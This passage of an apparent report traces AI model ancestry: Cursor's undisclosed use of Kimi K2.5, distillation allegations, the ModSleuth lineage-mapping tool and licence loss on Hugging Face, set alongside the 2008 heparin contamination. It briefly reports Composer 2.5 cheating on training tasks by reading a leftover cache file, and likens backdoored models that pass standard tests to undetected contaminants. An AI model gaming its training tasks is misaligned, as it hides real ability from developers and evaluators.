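Moonshot reported a higher SWE-bench Multilingual score for its own model, 73.0, which would put the base almost level with Composer 2. But on Cursor's own test, the further training made a large difference. The base's apparent contribution therefore ranges from 59% to nearly all of the final score, well above a quarter, depending on the task and who ran the test.

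They also cover only skills that Cursor was trying to improve. A tendency that Cursor neither trained against nor looked for, such as slanting answers on a political topic, could have come through almost unchanged. Further training can also change behaviour unintentionally, as Chen and colleagues found with prompt injection. EU guidance uses compute to decide when a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's legal duties. This makes some sense as a way of dividing responsibility, but customers cannot tell from the amount of compute which behaviours carried over.

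To find that out, someone would have to test both models for the behaviour. Kimi K2.5 is easier to test because anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. Composer is available only through Cursor and may soon change. The company says it has used customers' interactions as a training signal and released improved versions several times a day. A tester would need to record the exact time of each test, much as a drug inspector records a batch number.

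### The licence and the missing name

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence, which is common in open-source software. The standard version lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as copies carry the original copyright notice. Customers of a hosted model never receive a copy, so they may never see the notice.

Moonshot added a condition for large businesses. A commercial product or service that uses the model or anything derived from it must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor very likely passed the revenue threshold, since its 50,000 business customers would reach it by paying an average of $400 a month each, even without individual subscribers.

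On a plain reading of the public licence, Cursor should have shown the name to its users. Robinson said Cursor complied through its terms with Fireworks. This is plausible, because a copyright owner can offer the same work to different customers on different terms. Moonshot, which would have had the strongest reason to complain, also said it had authorised the arrangement. But permission to use a model does not necessarily include permission to leave out its name, and the companies have not published the contract. In May 2026 the consultancy blog Digital Applied (2026) still described the attribution question as publicly unresolved.

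Even if Cursor met every legal obligation, its customers could still reasonably complain. Without the base model's name, a business that wanted to check a supplier's country of origin, or look up what security researchers had found in Kimi K2.5, could not do so. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* accepts that Cursor's training was probably real and substantial, but points out that this does not explain why the launch post did not name the base model.

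The reuse itself also seems ordinary. Moonshot published its model so that others could build on it, and welcomed Cursor's use of it. The Decoder calls the practice common and often sensible, and objects only to selling the result under a new brand without disclosing its origin. It suggests that Cursor kept quiet to avoid admitting that it could not build a leading model alone. This motive is a guess, but Cursor's vague answer about the first Composer makes a simple oversight harder to believe.

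The two readings are compatible. Cursor seems to have had permission to use the model and did a great deal of work on it, but it failed to tell customers which base model it had used, and they had reason to want to know. The later correction was also incomplete. Cursor named Kimi K2.5 and thanked its developers in *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush), but the launch post still did not name the base after Cursor added a mention of the report, so readers had to follow the link to find out.

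### What Cursor disclosed about its later models

Cursor kept its promise with the next release, Composer 2.5, which came out on 18 May. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* stated that the model used the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) as Composer 2.

This identified the source of the weights but not everything that had shaped them. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. In one type, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, noted that the company did not disclose the model that created the tasks or the data used for the additional pretraining. Whatever model wrote those tasks is also an ancestor of Composer 2.5, through its training data.

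Composer 2.5 learned to cheat on some of its training tasks, for example by recovering a deleted function's details from a leftover cache file. Cursor used monitoring tools to diagnose the problem. This fault, too, arose at Cursor's own tier, and knowing the name of the base model would not have helped anyone find it.

In July 2026 Cursor and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, released Grok 4.5, whose ancestry is harder to trace. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the two companies trained it jointly and names no outside base model. A newsletter review, *Model Drop*, found that it had no model card at launch, although Musk's AI company had published cards for some earlier Grok models.

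Grok 4.5 may nevertheless have inherited something from Kimi K2.5. Cursor says in its post that large groups of AI agents built training environments for the new model, and that this was one way it used "the previous model" to speed up work on the next one. If that means Composer 2.5, which Cursor calls its previous model in the same post, then a descendant of Kimi K2.5 helped create Grok 4.5's training material. The training data also included trillions of tokens from Cursor, some of them recording how developers worked with AI agents. Cursor offered models from several companies, so the recordings could also contain output from those models, but Cursor does not say in the post whether it removed that output.

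SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026). OpenAI later got into a dispute with Cursor over distillation and, according to the research firm IDC (2026), cited Musk's acknowledgement under oath that xAI, his AI company, had trained Grok on OpenAI's outputs in breach of its terms. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* mentions a "new, larger base model" and links to a model card, but does not name the base. By the end of November the product had also been renamed Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. A customer trying to work out which model wrote a piece of code in March would now first have to connect the two brands.

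### The allegation one tier further up

Less than a month before Composer 2 came out, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) alleged that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they wanted the answers to improve their own models. If some of those answers helped to train Kimi K2.5, Claude is also an ancestor of Composer 2.

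Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot (about a fifth of the total), over 13 million to MiniMax, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot's requests allegedly came through hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to recognise as a single operation. They focused on coding, data analysis, computer vision, and agents that use tools or operate a computer. Anthropic says Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's step-by-step reasoning.

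Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a company with high confidence, using internet addresses, details attached to the requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It said the request details for Moonshot matched the public profiles of senior staff. That would be strong evidence if outsiders could see it, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying logs. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot, and used the same post to argue for US export controls on advanced chips. Both facts are reasons to want independent confirmation, though neither makes the allegation false.

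Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the three developers of violating "corporate law". Anthropic itself made the narrower claim that they had breached its terms of service and its regional restrictions, since it does not sell access to Claude in China. It also described distillation as a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models.

The clearest public replies concern a later model, Kimi K3. After Moonshot released it in July 2026, US officials accused the company of distilling American models to build it. According to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese government rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers thought the claims lacked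 evidence. These replies do not settle the February allegation, which rested on account records rather than on the qualities of a finished model.

Even if Anthropic identified the accounts correctly, several links between Claude and Composer 2 would still be unproven. Anthropic did not show that Moonshot trained on the answers, or say which model it might have used them for. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 in late January, about four weeks before the allegation, and Anthropic gave no dates for Moonshot's activity, so some or all of the exchanges could have come too late to affect that model. By contrast, Anthropic said it had caught MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training.

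No one has shown that a particular trait passed from Claude to Kimi K2.5 and remained after Cursor's training. Anthropic warned that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but this was a general prediction, and Anthropic reported no tests of Kimi K2.5.

A resemblance between Composer 2 and Claude alone would not fill these gaps. Claude's writing could have reached Composer 2 through Moonshot, but also through the code that Cursor collected for continued pretraining, since programmers publish a lot of code that Claude helped them write. To tell these routes apart, an investigator would need Moonshot's and Cursor's training records, or at least a test showing that Kimi K2.5 already resembled Claude before Cursor started work on it.

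## The models behind Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, rebuilt from public documents

Cursor and Moonshot kept most of their training records private, so outsiders could establish only part of Composer 2's ancestry. Some developers publish far more. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released its language model Olmo 3 together with the training data and code, which outsiders can use to look for its ancestors. Even so, Adhikesaven and colleagues spent many hours tracing a single model's ancestry by hand and could not produce a reasonably complete list.

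Nobody had gathered the existing records of how these models were built in one place. For example, Olmo 3's developers used another model to turn scanned documents into text. That model has its own parent and training data, which its makers described elsewhere, and some of that data may have come from yet another model. To trace these links, Adhikesaven and colleagues built ModSleuth, which uses Anthropic's AI agent Claude Code to read public documents and map everything upstream of a model.

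### Direct and indirect dependencies

ModSleuth maps both direct dependencies, which affected the new model's training or weights, and indirect ones, which only influenced the developer's decisions. The rule for direct dependencies applies again at each step, so if a developer used a filter to choose training data, the data used to train the filter is also a direct dependency. A direct dependency can therefore be several steps away from the new model.

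An indirect dependency can be a model, a standard test that guided a design choice, or a method that the developer explicitly copied from another team. ModSleuth leaves out models that a paper cites only as background or for comparison with its own results.

### How ModSleuth builds its map

ModSleuth first gathers a release's official documents, including technical reports, model and dataset cards, code and announcements. It excludes third-party claims, so it would have missed the internal model name that revealed Composer 2's ancestry.

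ModSleuth then identifies the model or dataset each name refers to. This can be difficult because a paper may give only a name that several versions share. OLMoE-1B-7B, an older Ai2 model, has versions from September 2024 and January 2025, for example. ModSleuth arranges names in a hierarchy, from a whole family down to a particular release, and places each claim at the most specific level the evidence supports. If a report mentions only "Olmo 3 32B", which has several versions, ModSleuth does not assign the claim to a particular one.

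Next, ModSleuth rereads the documents and links the items. Each link records the upstream and downstream items, what happened between them, and excerpts from the sources. It rejects any link without supporting evidence. When two sources disagree, it flags the conflict for a separate audit and passes anything still unresolved to a person.

Finally, it repeats the process for every ancestor it found. A user can search all branches evenly, follow one chain as far as it goes, or focus on the ancestors with the most connections.

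### Three ways to count the links

Adhikesaven and colleagues tested ModSleuth on four well-documented releases: Olmo 3; Nemotron 3 Super, a large model from the chip maker Nvidia; DR Tulu, an Ai2 model for researching questions; and SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face. They gave the same task to three OpenAI systems and to Claude Code with a single prompt.

| Release | Best rival system | ModSleuth, comparable count | ModSleuth, wider count | Longest chain |
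|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 91 | 305 | 481 | 8 steps |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 156 | 613 | 1,023 | 5 steps |
| DR Tulu | 46 | 44 | 62 | 2 steps |
| SmolLM3 | 77 | 98 | 127 | 3 steps |
| All four | 314 | 1,060 | 1,654 | 8 steps |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, the best rival overall, found 314 verified links, compared with ModSleuth's 1,060. Almost all of ModSleuth's advantage came from Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, which have long and complicated histories. On DR Tulu, ModSleuth found slightly fewer links than GPT-5.5 Pro, so a single prompt may be enough to trace a simple model.

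ModSleuth's totals differ because they count different sets of links. The narrowest, 484, includes only links with one of the four releases at the downstream end. The 1,060 total adds links further upstream that ModSleuth found while investigating that release, and is the fairest comparison with the rival systems. The 1,654 total also includes upstream links that ModSleuth found while investigating something else. For instance, if ModSleuth found a link showing how a dataset was made while it was investigating Nemotron, that link would also count for Olmo 3 if Olmo 3 depended on the same dataset. The total for all four releases counts each shared link once.

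Of the 1,654 links, 1,191 are direct. Of these, 813 connect models to the data they trained on. Another 350 are operations on training data. Most of these lead to models that generated, filtered or rewrote the data, but a few lead to datasets. Only 28 involve weights passed from one model to another. For these four releases, an investigator who looked only for copied weights would have missed most of the ways earlier models shaped later ones.

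A customer who read only the model cards would not have done much better. ModSleuth's full graph has 9,112 links, many of them between related models that are not upstream of the four releases. Hugging Face cards were the only source for 7% of these links, and another 33% had evidence in more than one type of source, so at most about 40% could have appeared on a card. Nearly a quarter of the links appeared only in code.

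### From Claude to DR Tulu

The DR Tulu paper says in its main text that OpenAI models generated the training data. An appendix adds that fine-tuning also used step-by-step records from Ai2 ScholarQA, a system that answers scientific questions by searching and summarising research papers. ModSleuth followed the reference to ScholarQA's code, where the default model is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. This gives a chain from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to ScholarQA to DR Tulu, which a reader could not have learned from the main text.

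The evidence for the first step is weaker than for the second. It is the software's default choice of model, which somebody could have changed, so it does not prove that Claude wrote these particular records. A log from the original run would be better evidence. Ai2 made both ScholarQA and DR Tulu, so it could have kept such a log and passed it on without asking an outside supplier.

### From Llama 3 to SmolLM3

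The chain behind SmolLM3 has one more step, and the model at the top helped select training text without writing any of it. Hugging Face's card for SmolLM3 lists FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, among the training data. FineMath's card describes a classifier, a small model that scored web pages to help decide which to keep. According to the classifier's own card, it was trained on ratings of educational value written by Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

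Llama 3 therefore influenced which pages SmolLM3 was trained on. If Llama 3 tended to give low scores to a certain kind of mathematics, the classifier would probably have learned to do the same, and SmolLM3 would have been trained on less of it. Searching FineMath for sentences in Llama's style would not reveal this influence. An investigator would have to read three cards in the right order, because Hugging Face does not name Llama as a source on SmolLM3's own card.

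The chain also raises a legal question. Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbids using the model's output to improve any large language model other than Llama 3 and its derivatives. Adhikesaven and colleagues leave open whether this covers ratings used to train a classifier that then selected data for another model. A company that builds on SmolLM3 would want to know about this question.

Adhikesaven and colleagues discussed their findings with the models' developers, some of whom seem not to have known about all of the links either. This problem differs from Cursor's silence about Kimi K2.5, because even a developer that wants to be open cannot disclose an ancestor it doesn't know about.

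### Other ancestors of Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3

Three-quarters of Olmo 3's links lead to models or datasets from outside Ai2. The links reach 90 outside models and 13 of Ai2's own. Alibaba's Qwen models are especially prominent. Ai2 disclosed in its paper that Qwen3-32B acted as a judge, and its training scripts show that the model scored answers to reinforcement learning tasks that had no checkable solution. Qwen3-32B also wrote some of the answers that Ai2 used to teach Olmo 3 which of two responses to prefer.

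One version, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, has a less visible Qwen ancestor. Its training data came partly from earlier Olmo 3 models, and Ai2 had used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to rewrite code for one stage of those models' training. Ai2 does not mention this Qwen link on the RL-Zero model cards.

Nvidia also used a Qwen model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, to build a reward model that scored Nemotron 3 Super's answers during reinforcement learning. To find this out, an investigator needs the Nemotron paper, the reward model's card, and the card for the reward model's training data. Some of Nvidia's published training mixtures contain placeholders for some of the data, and users have to run a script to fetch the missing parts from other developers.

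These shared ancestors would matter if one of them turned out to have a serious fault. In ModSleuth's graph, Qwen models directly influenced the training of 167 other models and datasets, and Llama models influenced 157. A developer who avoided Qwen as a base model could still be using data that a Qwen model had written or selected.

The map can also give reason to doubt test results. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super partly on data derived from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, then reported the model's score on the same set as one of its main results. For another model, Nemotron-Cascade, Nvidia removed training examples that came from the same software projects as the test. Nvidia may not have trained Nemotron 3 Super on the test answers, but the high score is weaker evidence of general ability than it would be if the training data were unrelated to the test.

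Some of the links show careful work. Ai2 remade several mathematics and programming datasets with Qwen models instead of Llama, whose licence is more restrictive. It also reused reasoning examples from an Nvidia dataset, but kept only those produced by DeepSeek and Qwen models without any use of Llama. Ai2 could do this because it knew which models had been used on each example, information that few buyers of AI products have.

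### Who checked the links

Nobody has a complete list of any modern model's ancestors, so Adhikesaven and colleagues could not measure what share ModSleuth had found. They counted verified links instead. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the cited evidence, searched the web for confirmation, and marked each link as verified, refuted or unclear. For the wider count, they used Claude Opus 4.7.

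ModSleuth runs on Claude Code, so the systems that found and checked the links may share some blind spots. Adhikesaven and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that models from another developer should repeat the checks. The excerpts attached to each link help, because a person can use them to check any link that matters. But counting verified links rewards a system for finding more of them without measuring how many it missed.

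In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) took the slower approach of mapping 15 families of models, both open and closed, by hand. They recorded 2,778 links and chains of up to nine steps. They criticise ModSleuth for its lack of manual validation. That criticism seems fair for the headline counts, although ModSleuth did send some unresolved conflicts to people.

Hong and colleagues' map of Olmo 3 has 681 items and 1,357 links, nearly three times as many as ModSleuth's wider count. The two teams counted different things, so the gap does not mean ModSleuth missed two-thirds of them. Hong and colleagues sort links into 13 types and include websites and models that help a finished product while it runs. They leave out borrowed methods, which ModSleuth includes. Both teams found long chains behind Olmo 3, and this agreement is better evidence than either total.

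### Why open developers appear to have more ancestors

Both maps show only links that somebody has declared. Olmo 3 accounts for about half of the links that Hong and colleagues found across all 15 families, most likely because Ai2 published so much about it. A model released with a short announcement and no training details would have a small map even if its developer had used hundreds of other models. For this reason, Adhikesaven and colleagues warn readers not to compare models by their number of dependencies.

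A buyer who preferred the model with the fewest known ancestors would tend to choose the most secretive developer, which would give developers a reason to disclose less. It would be more useful to ask how much of a model's training the developer has documented, and to test the model more thoroughly if the record has gaps.

A link between two models also does not prove that a fault passed from one to the other. The chain from Llama 3 to SmolLM3 shows where an influence could have entered, but nobody has shown that Llama's ratings caused a particular weakness in SmolLM3. Experiments have shown that traits can pass through training data, but each suspected case needs its own test. Hong and colleagues give a rare example with evidence of both the link and the effect. According to Anthropic's report on Claude 4, an early version was accidentally trained on false statements generated by Claude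 3, and then repeated them. Anthropic had access to both models and the training data, which most investigators would not have.

### How parent names go missing or wrong on Hugging Face

Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 are unusually well documented. For most models on Hugging Face, the easiest evidence of ancestry is a field on the model card where the uploader can name a parent. *modelDNA* (2026) counted 2.9 million models on the site in July 2026 and describes the field as "optional, unverified, and frequently absent". Hugging Face once asked volunteers to help fill in missing entries by hand.

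Chen and colleagues found that developers often leave the field empty but rarely name the wrong parent. Even a correct name may not identify the exact weights, because developers can change a model after releasing it. Chen and colleagues also found substantive updates to about 8% of all models on the site, but only 0.1% used the field that points users to a newer version.

The parent names that developers declare can also be ambiguous or wrong. In *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, Stalnaker examined 760,460 models from July 2024. In 16,477 cases, developers had given a parent's name without its owner, as in "roberta-base" instead of "FacebookAI/roberta-base". Most who wrote "roberta-base" probably meant FacebookAI's model, but 39 others had the same name. Stalnaker could not match another 2,501 declarations to any model, perhaps because the parent had been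 deleted or renamed, or its name misspelled. A further 675 models were listed as their own parents.

Every model on the site also has a unique, permanent identifier, but Stalnaker found nobody using it to name a parent. People use model names instead, which can change. Stalnaker found 596 models that had been renamed, and references to the old names do not update automatically. Hugging Face usually redirects visitors to the new name, but it is unclear what would happen if somebody else took over the old one.

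Drug makers have a similar problem with invoices that leave out batch numbers. A record can be accurate and still not identify which drum or model a customer received.

Researchers can check a model's declared parent by comparing the two models' weights. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, did this for a set of open models and found several whose declared parents may be wrong. He also found an apparent error in a collection of model pairs that other researchers assembled to evaluate ancestry tests. The collection lists a different parent for an Nvidia model than Nvidia's own model card does. Such an error could make an accurate test look worse than it is.

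Some of the missing information is available elsewhere on the card. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) ignored the parent field and collected the model names mentioned in the card's text. The correct parent was among them in 54% of about 2,000 test cases, almost as good a result as that of a more complicated method that learned from the network of known links. But the test used models whose parents were already on record, and developers who fill in the field may also write better cards, so the method may work less well when the field is empty.

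Software can also guess at missing entries. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and method of reuse, such as fine-tuning or merging, were empty. They trained a system to predict these entries from each model's settings file and tags. With the predictions added, they could follow the method of reuse from step to step in 131,788 chains of models, up from 31,795. But the added entries are only predictions, and the system does not predict which model was the parent.

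### How licence terms disappear along a chain

Licences are another way to check how well information passes between developers. Some include conditions, such as a ban on commercial use or surveillance, that should still apply when somebody builds on the work. If developers fail to record even these conditions, they are unlikely to pass on a warning about a flaw.

Many models have no stated licence. Stalnaker found one for only 38% of models, and Chen and colleagues found that 28% of the popular text models in their sample had none. When a model does have a licence, the next developer often replaces it. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at software projects that used models from Hugging Face. They found that in 35.5% of the steps from model to application, developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones, which allow almost any use.

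*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, added the training data. It followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Permissive licences survived the whole chain in 95% of cases, while every category with stricter obligations survived in fewer than 7%. The 95% figure probably overstates how carefully people pass on permissive terms, because many developers would have chosen a permissive licence whatever the dataset's terms were. The low survival of the stricter terms is more informative.

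They also found that 62% of the chains included at least one dataset, model or application with no declared licence. One example involves all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model for comparing sentences that 1,656 applications in the study used. Its card gives a permissive licence, so someone who reads only that has no reason to suspect gaps or restrictions in the licences of its training data. But nine of its 21 declared training datasets had no licence, and three had licences that require anything derived from them to keep the same terms.

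The Books3 dataset had more serious consequences. It contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under the permissive MIT licence without the copyright owners' consent. Companies including Anthropic trained models on it and released them under their own terms. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026. The dataset's licence, like the purity figure on the certificate for Panama's glycerine, had looked reliable to people further along the chain who did not know where it came from.

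Jewitt and colleagues could follow only the models whose developers had declared their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. They also tracked licence labels rather than the full legal terms, so a missing label does not prove that anyone broke the law.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how quickly restrictions vanish as models descend from one another. They started with 1,916 models whose licences restricted harmful uses, and followed 133,812 descendants. The share of descendants with a visible restriction fell by half every 1.31 steps. If h is the number of steps from the original model, the share is roughly

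2^(−h/1.31),

which gives about 59% after one step and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues then asked more broadly whether the public record contained enough information to decide if any restriction applied. After one step, it did for only 38% of models. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, but fell to 9% by the seventh. The shares are low partly because the researchers usually treated a model as undecidable if any of its ancestors lacked a licence, even when the model had one itself. This rule is strict, but it reflects the position of a buyer who cannot tell what terms an unknown ancestor carried.

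Ordinary software seems to lose this information more slowly. Xu and colleagues compared the models with packages from PyPI, the main public library of Python code, where a program lists the other packages it needs in a form computers can read. The packages' licence terms weakened over the first two steps and then levelled off. The researchers measured strictness on a different scale for software, so the two rates of decline can't be compared directly, but the different patterns suggest that openness alone doesn't explain the loss.

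They also simulated some remedies. One was for Hugging Face to copy a parent's licence automatically to any descendant without one. This helped trace the record further only if the site applied it to more than half of the models with missing licences, because many families have no licence upstream to copy. Requiring every model to have a definite licence, with a restrictive one as the default, began to help when the site applied it to only a quarter of them.

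## Contaminated heparin that passed the standard tests

When a supplier's records are missing, a buyer can still test the product, but the tests may miss a contaminant. In 2007 and 2008, companies tested heparin, a widely used blood thinner, and contaminated batches passed. Unlike in Panama, where a specific test for the poison existed but nobody ran it, the official standard for heparin had no test for the contaminant.

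Doctors have used heparin since the 1930s to stop blood from clotting, including during surgery and dialysis. Heparin comes mainly from pig intestines, and more than half of the world's finished heparin is made from raw material from China.

### From village workshops to Baxter

GAO's *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a supply chain that began with thousands of small pig farms. Village workshops extracted crude heparin from the pigs' intestines. Consolidators bought batches from several workshops, mixed them and sold the mixture to factories that refined it into the active ingredient.

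One of these factories was Changzhou SPL, the Chinese plant of Scientific Protein Laboratories, a Wisconsin company. It supplied Baxter, which made the finished vials and sold about half of the heparin used in the United States. After a consolidator mixed the batches, nobody could tell from the crude heparin alone which workshop a contaminant had come from.

Oversight was also weak later in the supply chain. According to Pew, a US policy organisation, Baxter began buying from the Changzhou plant in 2004 but did not audit it until 2007, relying until then on another company's earlier assessment. The FDA approved the plant without inspecting it, partly because staff confused it with another site in the agency's database. China classified it as a chemical plant, so it was not registered with the Chinese drug regulator and probably received no oversight from the Chinese authorities.

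The FDA later warned Changzhou SPL that it had no adequate system for evaluating its suppliers of crude heparin. BioPharm International's *Heparin Contamination More Widespread than First Thought* (2008) reported the company's reply that none of the faults listed in the warning had caused or contributed to the contamination. Better supplier checks might not have caught the contaminant, since the standard tests missed it, but they would have left investigators with better records for tracing it.

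### Why the clotting test missed it

The contaminant was over-sulfated chondroitin sulfate. Ordinary chondroitin sulfate is a cheap substance from animal cartilage that some people take for arthritis. Somebody had chemically added sulfate groups to it, so that each pair of sugars in its chain carried about four. Heparin is also a chain of paired sugars, and most of its pairs carry three. The altered substance resembled heparin and slowed clotting as heparin does, but cost about a hundredth as much to make.

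The US Pharmacopeia's standard relied on a clotting test to measure heparin's potency. In *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis*, Szajek, Chess and colleagues (2016) explain that heparin had no simple standard for identity because it is a mixture of chains with different lengths and sulfate patterns. This made it easier to check that a batch worked than to define exactly what it should contain.

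Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues (2019), in *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin*, describe a "fatal flaw" in this approach, which assumed that any contaminant would make a batch less potent. That is true of an inactive filler, but not necessarily of a substance that also slows clotting. One laboratory clotting test did find less activity in contaminated samples than in pure heparin, but a batch could pass the official test without matching pure heparin exactly.

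A potency test measures what a substance does, while an identity test checks what it is. Passing a potency test is often good evidence of identity, because few substances would slow clotting to the right degree by chance. It is much weaker evidence when someone can deliberately choose a substance that will pass. Backdoored AI models that score normally on standard tests present a similar problem.

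One group of researchers cited by GAO argued that the culprit chose the contaminant deliberately, using knowledge of its effect on clotting, but nobody has proved that the culprit had the clotting test in mind.

### How chemists told the two substances apart

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) can distinguish heparin from the contaminant by their structure. It measures signals from the hydrogen nuclei of a sample in a strong magnetic field. The position of each signal depends on the surrounding atoms. Both substances contain a small cluster of atoms called an acetyl group, but it is attached to a different sugar in each. The acetyl signal appears at about 2.05 parts per million on the instrument's scale in heparin and at about 2.15 in the contaminant, so a contaminated batch has an extra peak regardless of how well it prevents clotting.

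Capillary electrophoresis separates molecules by pulling them through a very narrow tube with an electric field. The contaminant's extra sulfate groups give it more negative charge than heparin, so it moves differently and shows up separately.

Devlin and colleagues report that the versions of these tests introduced in 2008 could detect contamination as low as 0.5% with NMR and 1% with electrophoresis. In *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*, Mendes, Meneghetti and colleagues (2019) analysed 19 batches of crude heparin from one Chinese company and 12 finished batches from Changzhou SPL. They found contaminants in 17 of the crude batches, at 7.6% to 28.1%, and in eight of the finished ones, at 3.7% to 25.2%. Either test could have detected the contamination in all 25 contaminated batches.

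### From two children in St Louis to a recall

On 4 January 2008, two children at St. Louis Children's Hospital had severe allergic reactions during dialysis. Their eyes, lips and tongues swelled, and their blood pressure fell dangerously low. Alexis Elward, an infectious disease specialist, suspected a chemical cause because the reactions seemed to start as soon as the patients' blood reached the machine's tubing. Hospital records showed two similar cases from November.

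Washington University Outlook's *Drama in the Dialysis Unit* describes how staff changed the equipment, water sources and medicines, including the brand of heparin, and moved the clinic to another part of the hospital. This was a sensible way to protect patients, but because staff changed everything at once, they could not tell which item had been at fault. Four cases were also too few for a statistical study. The hospital alerted other dialysis centres, the FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and dozens of calls and e-mails about similar reactions followed.

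The FDA at first suspected a medical device and contacted its manufacturer. By 9 January the CDC had noticed a possible link to Baxter's heparin, and on 17 January Baxter recalled nine lots.

The CDC's investigators compared 21 dialysis centres that had reported reactions with 23 that had not. All 21 had used Baxter heparin, compared with only one of the 23. *Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin* (Blossom et al., 2008) reports 152 reactions in 113 patients across 13 states. The investigators knew which lot the patient had received for 54 of these reactions, and 52 of those involved a contaminated lot. They could not match the other reactions to a lot because hospitals did not routinely record lot numbers when giving heparin.

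Baxter soon wanted to recall almost all its heparin, but the FDA asked it to wait. A sudden shortage could also have killed patients, and the other main US supplier, APP, needed time to increase production. In the meantime, the FDA advised doctors who had only Baxter heparin to use the lowest necessary dose and give it as slowly as they could. The wider recall began on 29 February.

APP's main supplier was a Chinese manufacturer that other countries had linked to contaminated heparin. The FDA investigated and concluded that APP's US heparin was clean, but switching brands had not removed the risk of contamination earlier in the supply chain.

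The FDA lacked the equipment and expertise to identify the contaminant, so it turned to outside scientists. On 6 March it published tests that could distinguish good heparin from bad, and on 17 March it identified the contaminant. The Hospitalist describes a study of 29 lots in which researchers did not know which lots had been linked to reactions. HealthDay's *Heparin Contaminant Activates Contact System* reports that all 13 of the linked lots contained the contaminant.

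The researchers also found a likely mechanism. The contaminant set off a chain of reactions in blood plasma that can release bradykinin, a substance that widens blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. According to *The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate*, the contaminant caused a marked fall in blood pressure in rats and pigs, and a drug that blocks bradykinin prevented it.

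The GAO criticised the FDA for accepting help from two scientists without properly considering that they were paid consultants to firms associated with the contaminated heparin. This conflict of interest gives little reason to doubt the chemical findings, because other research groups later reached the same conclusion.

By April 2008, the contaminant had turned up in at least 11 countries. BioPharm International reported that the FDA knew of 10 Chinese firms in the supply chain, while PBS News Hour's *FDA Links Heparin Deaths to Contaminated Chinese Supply* (2008) reported 12 factories. In the United States, companies recalled at least 11 drug products and 72 medical devices.

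### How many people died

By April 2008 the FDA had received reports of 81 deaths since the start of 2007 among people who had used heparin. Later figures are higher. Devlin and colleagues attribute more than 100 deaths in North America to the contamination, and *Heparin Mimetics* mentions 246 recorded deaths among patients receiving heparin, but describes them only as potentially linked to the contamination.

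Patients who died after a dose of heparin did not necessarily die from the contaminant, since many were already very ill. The FDA examined 94 death reports in detail and judged that heparin was a probable or likely cause of three of the deaths, but none of those three reports gave a lot number, so the agency could not tell whether the heparin was contaminated.

Only 13 of the 94 reports gave lot numbers. In 12 cases, the FDA could establish whether the heparin was contaminated, and in five of them it was. The FDA rated heparin as a "possible" cause of death in two of those five cases. In the other three, it considered the link unlikely or could not assess it.

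The FDA therefore could not show that the contaminant had caused any particular death, though it may have killed many people. The FDA received reports of 176 harmful events involving heparin that took place in February 2008, compared with 13 in February 2007 and seven in February 2009. Publicity may have prompted some of the extra reports, but the increase, the CDC's comparison and the animal tests are together strong evidence that the contaminant caused the outbreak of reactions. The number of deaths it caused is much less certain, partly because so few hospitals had recorded a lot number.

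### The Chinese authorities' objections

Chinese officials disputed that the contaminant was to blame. Jin Shaohang, of the national institute that tests medicines, argued that some heparin linked to reactions did not contain it, and that other countries with contaminated heparin had seen no rise in severe reactions.

Jin was right that the match was imperfect. In the CDC's study, two of the 54 reactions with a known lot followed heparin without the contaminant. But heparin can occasionally cause allergic reactions on its own, so a few such cases are to be expected.

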